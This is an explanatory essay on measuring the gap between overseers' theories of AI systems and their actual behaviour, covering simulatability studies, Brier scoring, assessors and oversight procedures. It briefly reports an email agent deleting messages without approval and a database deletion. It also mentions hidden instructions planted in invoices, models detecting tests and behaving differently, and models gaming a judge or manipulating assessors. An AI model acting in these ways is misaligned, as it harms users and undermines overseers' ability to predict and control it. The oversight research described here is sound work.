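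Yue blamed compaction for losing her instruction, but a leftover line in OpenClaw's instruction files could also explain the deleted emails. She had removed every line she could find that told it to be proactive, though she told a questioner that she might have missed one and had not figured that part out. The weeks in the test inbox are better evidence than the disaster itself, because a leftover line would probably have caused trouble there too, whereas compaction happens only when there is a lot of text. This favors Yue's explanation, although both causes may have contributed.

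In Springer and Whittaker's own experiments, people struggled with the same problem. Participants wrote about an emotional experience while an "E-meter" rated how positive or negative their writing was. The meter gave each of 600 words a weight and added up the weights of those that appeared. Participants who saw only a gauge came up with very different theories when its rating seemed wrong. Some thought it measured typing speed, and one suspected it responded to tone of voice or moved at random. A wrong rating fits all of these theories. In the first study, with 12 students, only half of those who started with the gauge alone worked out how the meter operated.

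Other participants saw each word highlighted in a color that showed how the meter had interpreted it. One student who had found the meter inaccurate later saw the highlighting and realized that the meter had treated a friend's arrest as partly positive because of the words "my best friend".

### False alarms

A false alarm is an event that leads someone to give up a sound theory. The title of Springer and Whittaker's paper comes from a student who thought that the E-meter classed words as positive or negative and compared the totals. This theory was nearly right. But the highlighted words, which showed how the system really worked, didn't fit the pattern the student expected, and the student soon described the theory as "falling apart".

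The second study, with 41 people online, suggests when this happens. Participants saw either the gauge alone or the gauge with highlighting, and then rated the meter's accuracy. From the researchers' statistical model, the effect of adding the highlighting was roughly

change in perceived accuracy = −1.4 + 1.06 × gap,

where the gap is the difference between how positive participants thought their writing was and how positive they thought the meter had judged it. If there was no gap, highlighting lowered the accuracy rating by 1.4 points. If the gap was 3 points, it raised the rating by about 1.8. The two effects balance at a gap of about 1.3. Highlighting therefore reassured people whose expectations the meter had violated and unsettled those who thought it was working.

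Some of this lost confidence was justified. One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw the meter count "thrilled" as very positive. Knowing about this weakness would help the participant predict the next rating. The meter was also off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so people who had seen only the gauge may have thought too highly of it. Each person in the second study saw only one version, so the model compares different people and doesn't show anyone changing their mind.

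A single failure can be a good reason to doubt a theory without being a good reason to drop it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that their theory predicts a system correctly 95% of the time, and thinks that otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. One wrong prediction should lower their confidence from 90% to 47%. If the next five predictions are right, it should rise to 96%. Someone who abandons the theory after the first failure never sees that evidence. Testing the theory a few more times also helps people avoid keeping a theory that no longer works, because if conditions have changed, more of the predictions will fail.

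### Keeping the lesson

The crew of the Lion Air flight before the crash had used switches to stop MCAS from automatically moving the nose down, but the next crew did not benefit from this discovery. After the earlier flight landed, its captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention the captain reporting the nose-down movement or the use of the switches. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) lists poor documentation of earlier problems among the maintenance failures that preceded the crash.

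People may also draw too narrow a lesson from an accident. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing developed a software update for MCAS. The NTSB was concerned more broadly that manufacturers and regulators were still using the same process, with its assumptions about pilots, to approve other aircraft. Fixing MCAS would not correct those assumptions. Two decades earlier, Woods and Sarter had warned that after an accident it is easy to adjust a display or add a line to a checklist and miss the general problem. Similarly, when airlines find a better way to teach pilots about automation, they tend to use it to shorten the course instead of teaching more.

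A lesson lasts longer if no one has to remember it. Replit now states in its documentation that a published app gets a production database separate from the one used in development. A new customer who has never heard of the deletion would be correct to hold the same theory as the SaaStr team.

An apology from the system is a much weaker safeguard, though people seem to value it. Ammari and colleagues suggest that the students who used ChatGPT more after it apologized found it rewarding to have a failed exchange put right. A satisfied user may see no need to ask what caused the failure. OpenClaw also apologized to Yue, writing that it had saved a "hard rule" to get her approval before acting and that "It won't happen again." Unless the software puts that rule back into the context after compaction, it could also be lost the next time the agent works through a large inbox.

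## How to measure a mismatch before it causes a failure

An overseer can find out that a theory is wrong before it causes a failure by predicting what a system will do in a set of cases, running those cases somewhere errors do no harm, and comparing the results with the predictions. Researchers have tried most parts of this method, though usually one at a time and with students or paid volunteers instead of the people who approve systems.

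### A procedure in six steps

Take the finance manager who approved a language model for printed invoices because she thinks it struggles only with text that people find hard to read. Her company is about to take on foreign suppliers. Their invoices are clearly printed, so she expects no trouble. The company could test her theory before it makes any payments:

1. Elicit the theory. Before showing the manager any results, ask her what the model gets right, what it gets wrong and why.
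2. Derive predictions. Work out what the theory implies for particular invoices, and note any for which it implies nothing.
3. Pick the cases. Include familiar ones (printed invoices in dollars), new ones (printed invoices in euros or yen) and likely disagreement cases.
4. Record probabilities. For each invoice, the manager writes down the chance that the model will read it correctly before anyone sees the output.
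5. Run the model and score the predictions, separately for each group of cases.
6. Link the gap to a decision. Agree in advance which result would lead the company to check more invoices or withhold approval.

In the first step, open questions should come before specific ones, because asking people about a belief can lead them to form it. Some YouTube viewers may have formed their theories about subscriptions only when an interviewer brought up the subject.

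Disagreement cases are the hardest to pick because nobody knows for certain which they are until the model has run. A rival theory helps to find them. Suppose a clerk suspects that the model reads every amount as dollars. The manager expects the model to fail on a blurred invoice in dollars and succeed on a crisp one in yen, while the clerk expects the opposite. Testing those two invoices can show which theory predicts better. Testing a crisp invoice in dollars wouldn't help, because both people expect the model to get it right.

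A test with many disagreement cases will make a theory look worse than it is in daily work, so the company has to weight the results by how often each kind of case will occur. If the manager correctly predicts what the model will do on 98% of domestic invoices and 60% of foreign ones, and a fifth of future invoices will be foreign, her accuracy at work should be about 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%.

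| Step | What researchers have tried | What is still mainly a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit the theory | Interviews, card exercises and written descriptions with users | Asking a committee before it approves a system |
| Derive predictions | Simulating what users' theories of a feed would predict | Doing the same with an overseer's theory of a language model |
| Pick the cases | Balancing cases the model gets right and wrong | Using rival theories to find disagreement cases |
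| Record probabilities | Forecasts by users, developers and outside experts | Keeping such a record for every approval |
| Score | Scoring people, programs and models | Scoring the overseers responsible for a system |
| Link to a decision | Calculating afterwards who should have decided which cases | Committing in advance to act on the result |

### Scoring 20 foreign invoices

Suppose the manager predicts a 95% chance of success for each of 20 foreign invoices, and the model reads 12 of them correctly. The Brier score measures how far off she was:

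Brier score = average of (p − v)²,

where p is the predicted chance of success, and v is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, use this score for programs that forecast whether a model will succeed, and it works the same way for people.

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
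|---|---|---|
| 95% for all 20 (the manager) | (12 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.95²) ÷ 20 | 0.36 |
| 60% for all 20 (the base rate) | (12 × 0.40² + 8 × 0.60²) ÷ 20 | 0.24 |
| 90% for ten invoices, of which 9 succeed, and 30% for the other ten, of which 3 succeed | (9 × 0.10² + 1 × 0.90² + 3 × 0.70² + 7 × 0.30²) ÷ 20 | 0.15 |

The manager would have done better by writing 50% for every invoice, which scores 0.25. The 60% base rate is a useful comparison, even though nobody could have known it beforehand, because Brier scores depend on how often the model succeeds. A score of 0.15 is good here but would be poor for a model that succeeds 95% of the time, since forecasting 95% every time would score about 0.05.

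The manager's score is worse than the yardstick by 0.1225, which is the square of her overconfidence, (0.95 − 0.60)². Correcting her overconfidence would only lower her score to 0.24. To reach 0.15, she would also have to know something about which invoices the model gets wrong. She has no reason to exaggerate under the Brier score, since someone who believes the chance is 80% gets the best expected score by writing 80%.

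Whether the gap matters depends on the costs. Suppose a check costs $5 and always catches an error, and a wrong payment on one of these small invoices costs $40. Checking saves money if the model fails more than 12.5% of the time. At 95% reliability, the manager would expect to lose $2 per unchecked invoice and would leave them unchecked. At 60%, the company would lose an average of $16 per unchecked invoice.

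Twenty cases are too few to measure the model's reliability well. Twelve successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. But even at 81%, the company would lose $7.60 on average per unchecked invoice, so the manager already knows enough to have the invoices checked. She would need more evidence to leave them unchecked. By the rule of three, she would need about 24 correct readings in a row to be 95% confident that the model fails less than 12.5% of the time.

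### Testing whether people can predict a model's output

The invoice test measures how well people predict whether the model will be right, while tests of simulatability measure how well they predict its output, right or wrong. In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts how a change to the input would affect the output.

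Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned these proposals into experiments that prevent people from scoring well without understanding the model. They measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. In the forward test, they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another, so that people couldn't read the answers off the explanations. Participants had to make a prediction for every input. They also chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject could predict most outputs of a model that is right 95% of the time just by doing the task themselves, without any theory of the model.

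Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses about two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted the review model's output 63% of the time and the income model's output 71% of the time.

Only two of the five ways of explaining the models clearly helped in any test. LIME, which lists the features that counted for and against an output, raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points. Showing people a similar example from the model's training data raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 10 points. The margins of error were around 9 points, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits.

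In one item, the model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and one explanation method gave that word as the reason. The researchers then changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and altered two other words. The model classified the edited review as negative, but the explanation did not help predict this because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". Across all the explanations students saw, only 7 of 13 responses predicted the change. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions.

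### Do a language model's own explanations help?

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to language models. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. The researchers measured an explanation's precision:

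precision = (related questions where the model answers as the explanation implies) ÷ (related questions for which the explanation implies an answer).

On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Its correlation with how plausible people found the explanation was only about 0.01 to 0.02. An overseer who approves of a model's reasoning therefore learns very little about how the model will answer the next question.

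Precision doesn't show how much an explanation adds, because people might have predicted the answers without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared how well 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because the explanation contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

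The choice of cases made far more difference than the explanations. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted correctly 82% of the time when the researchers had changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption in the original one. Someone who wanted to show that people understand GPT-4 could do so by choosing the first kind of question. Whoever runs the procedure should therefore choose the cases before collecting predictions, and not leave the choice to someone who wants the system approved.

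### Using models as stand-ins for people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real records, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the tested model's explanation of its first answer. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

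gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's human participants gained about 5%, though on different questions and an older model. A model's explanation of its own answer was also more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models draw on some knowledge of themselves.

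Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results show what the explanations contain, but not what a person would learn from them. Hong and Roth also had language models make predictions. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is rough because the models could decline to infer an answer, while people had to guess. But the model also matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found better agreement on the narrower task of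 judging what an explanation implies, with GPT-4 matching people about as well as they matched each other.

A model can also predict another model's output without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the method of *ConSim* (2025), in which a language model sees examples of another model's behavior and then predicts its output on new texts. In several datasets, predictors given only the task description and category names were right more than 70% of the time. The researchers had balanced the other model's right and wrong outputs, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. To reach 70%, the predictors had to reproduce at least 40% of the other model's errors, which a person might not make.

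Hiding the category names creates another shortcut. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0", the best-scoring explanation revealed only that Class 0 meant surgeon, and nothing about how the model decided. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) had already warned about predictors that guess from the input alone and explanations that give away the output. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases where the model is wrong, using several predictors, and including an explanation that deliberately leaks the answer but says nothing about how the model decides, to see whether it scores best.

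### Programs that forecast success

An overseer can also use an assessor, a program that predicts whether a model will succeed on an input before the model answers. *PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, gives the example of two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, so a human can take over after dark. The other makes fewer errors overall, but at random, so the driver can't tell when to intervene. The first system can be safer even though it makes more errors overall.

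The benchmark therefore scores a model and an assessor together, by the share of inputs the pair can accept while keeping errors within a chosen limit. Of the 20 foreign invoices, the most accurate forecaster could accept the ten with a 90% forecast, and nine of those were right. With a limit of 10% errors, the model and that forecaster could handle half of the invoices.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairings of 41 models with 12 simple assessors. Most assessors did about as well as a trivial forecast. With a 20% error rate allowed, the best pairs could accept a good share of questions, but that share dropped sharply at 10%. Results were worse on a benchmark the assessors had not trained on. People may not do much better. In a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini, which the paper cites, players only marginally beat chance at predicting GPT-4's performance.

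Assessors improve when they have better information about the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method in which a language model follows written instructions to rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it demands. The tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half of the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

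The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and trained an assessor for each of 15 models. They then paired questions a model got right with questions it got wrong, and counted how often its assessor had given the question it got right a higher chance of being answered correctly.

| Test questions | ADeLe | Assessor that reads the question text (a fine-tuned language model) |
|---|---|---|
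| From familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| From new tasks | 81% | 79% |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

Guessing would give 50%. The two assessors performed differently only under new conditions, so a company that tested them on familiar work would have had no reason to prefer ADeLe. ADeLe's results also got worse under new conditions, especially for models that reason before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the figure fell from 85% to 71%. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, a problem that will have grown as models have improved.

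Good performance on one task doesn't guarantee good performance on another, even within the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets. In each task, a model predicted one column of a table from the others, such as a person's income from their age and job. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. The share between datasets rose to 53% after the researchers adjusted for how predictable each column was, so models do have stronger and weaker subjects. But an overseer needs to know whether the answers are right, and a good result on one column was little help in predicting that for another column in the same table.

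### Forecasts by experts and by the models themselves

Experts' forecasts are easier to score if the question is precise. The survey about emergent misalignment asked how surprising each result would be. If it had asked for the probability that more than 10% of the model's answers to a fixed set of questions would be misaligned, each forecast could have been given a Brier score.

Another possibility is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had language models estimate their chance of solving programming tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. Each model could solve about half of the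 tasks, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the tasks, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and earned almost nothing. On longer programming tasks, all of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Users who ask an agent halfway through whether it will succeed may therefore get a worse answer than they would have at the start.

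Models have also learned to predict their own answers to simple questions, in work by Felix Binder and others that Barkan and colleagues cite. In early experiments, researchers have trained small models to predict how fine-tuning on one subject would change their answers on another. These models beat simple baselines when the effect was fairly easy to guess, such as when training on bad career advice led to bad financial advice. They have not yet predicted an effect that would surprise people, which is the kind an overseer would most need to know about in advance.

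Another weakness of a model's forecast of itself is that whatever makes the model behave badly may also make the forecast wrong. *PredictaBoard* excludes assessors that rely on the model's output, partly so that the model can't manipulate them.

### Three responses to a measured gap

Once the company knows that the manager overestimates the model on foreign invoices, it can teach her, make the model more predictable, or adopt a procedure that works even if her theory is wrong.

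**Teaching the person.** Hussein Mozannar and colleagues developed software that finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI system too much or too little, describes each group in plain language, and has people practice on examples. In a 2023 study, this training made people about 5% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in road images with an AI's help. It did not clearly help people who answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, and advice on when to rely on the AI made people less accurate when they got it without the training. In an earlier experiment, people improved when they drew the right lessons from the examples, but not everyone did.

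Training takes time and can go out of date when the model changes. It may also be worth less than it seems. If the manager learned to recognize the ten invoices that the model reads with 90% reliability, she could leave those unchecked and have the others checked, at an average cost of

(0.10 × $40 + $5) ÷ 2 = $4.50 per invoice.

Checking everything costs $5 per invoice and requires no knowledge of the model, so the training saves only 50 cents on each one. If the training took $500 of staff time, it would pay for itself after 1,000 foreign invoices, provided that no update first changed which invoices the model gets wrong. Knowledge of the model is worth more when checks are expensive, and at $15 per check the same training would save $5.50 per invoice. If the system acts before anyone can check its output, people may have only their theory of the model to rely on.

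Making the model more predictable helps every user at once. Developers can train a new version to avoid errors the old one didn't make, which improves compatibility between the two, or use an assessor to send doubtful inputs to a person. These methods reduce either accuracy or the amount of work the system does. In *PredictaBoard*, keeping errors below 10% meant rejecting a large share of the questions. Predictability is also not a useful goal by itself, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

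Chen and colleagues suggest training models to write explanations that help others predict their behavior, with a language model as the judge. The shortcuts that Poché and colleagues found are a reason for caution, because a model trained this way might learn to write whatever helps the judge without becoming easier for people to predict.

Some procedures don't require an accurate theory of how the AI behaves. A company can check every payment above a certain amount, keep actions reversible, limit what an agent can access, or review a random sample of the agent's work. The evidence for such measures comes from products as well as experiments. Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and Replit now keeps test and live databases separate. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could check the scores against independent records.

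These procedures cost money on every case, including the many where nothing is wrong, and they slow the system down. They also depend on assumptions that can be wrong. OpenAI thought that the agents it was testing in July 2026 were isolated, and the clerk who checks invoices may miss errors. But testing whether a clerk catches planted errors is usually easier than working out everything a language model might do.

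The company should start by checking every foreign invoice, since that immediately cuts the cost from $16 to $5 per invoice. It can use the results to find out which invoices the model reads reliably, and decide later whether training the manager is worthwhile. A developer with millions of users has more reason to invest in predictability, because all of its customers would benefit and none could afford the investment alone.

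### Conditions, overseers and predictions that change

The procedure can test only conditions that somebody has thought of. The company tested foreign currencies because it knew foreign suppliers were coming. It would not have included invoices with hidden instructions to the model unless someone had heard of that trick. Boeing tested pilots on the stabilizer movement it expected, but not with the false sensor readings that could cause that movement. Random samples of real work can reveal conditions nobody foresaw, but only after those conditions have begun. Even well-chosen cases can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

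The people making the predictions may not resemble those who will oversee the system. Hase and Bansal's students had technical training, and Hong and Roth's participants were volunteers with nothing at stake. A hospital that tests its three most interested doctors will learn little about how a tired colleague predicts on a night shift. Even the right people may predict more carefully when someone is scoring them. The company could reduce this problem by collecting forecasts during ordinary work, for example by occasionally asking the manager for a probability before showing the model's reading of an invoice.

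Making predictions can also change the theory that the test is supposed to measure. A manager who has to give a probability for an invoice in yen may think about currencies for the first time, and her forecast will then be better than the belief behind her original approval. Seeing the results changes her theory again. After eight failures in 20 invoices, she may also start to distrust the model on domestic invoices, where it still works. The company should therefore withhold the results until she has finished all her predictions, and save some domestic and foreign invoices for a second test, because her first score will be out of date once she has seen the results.
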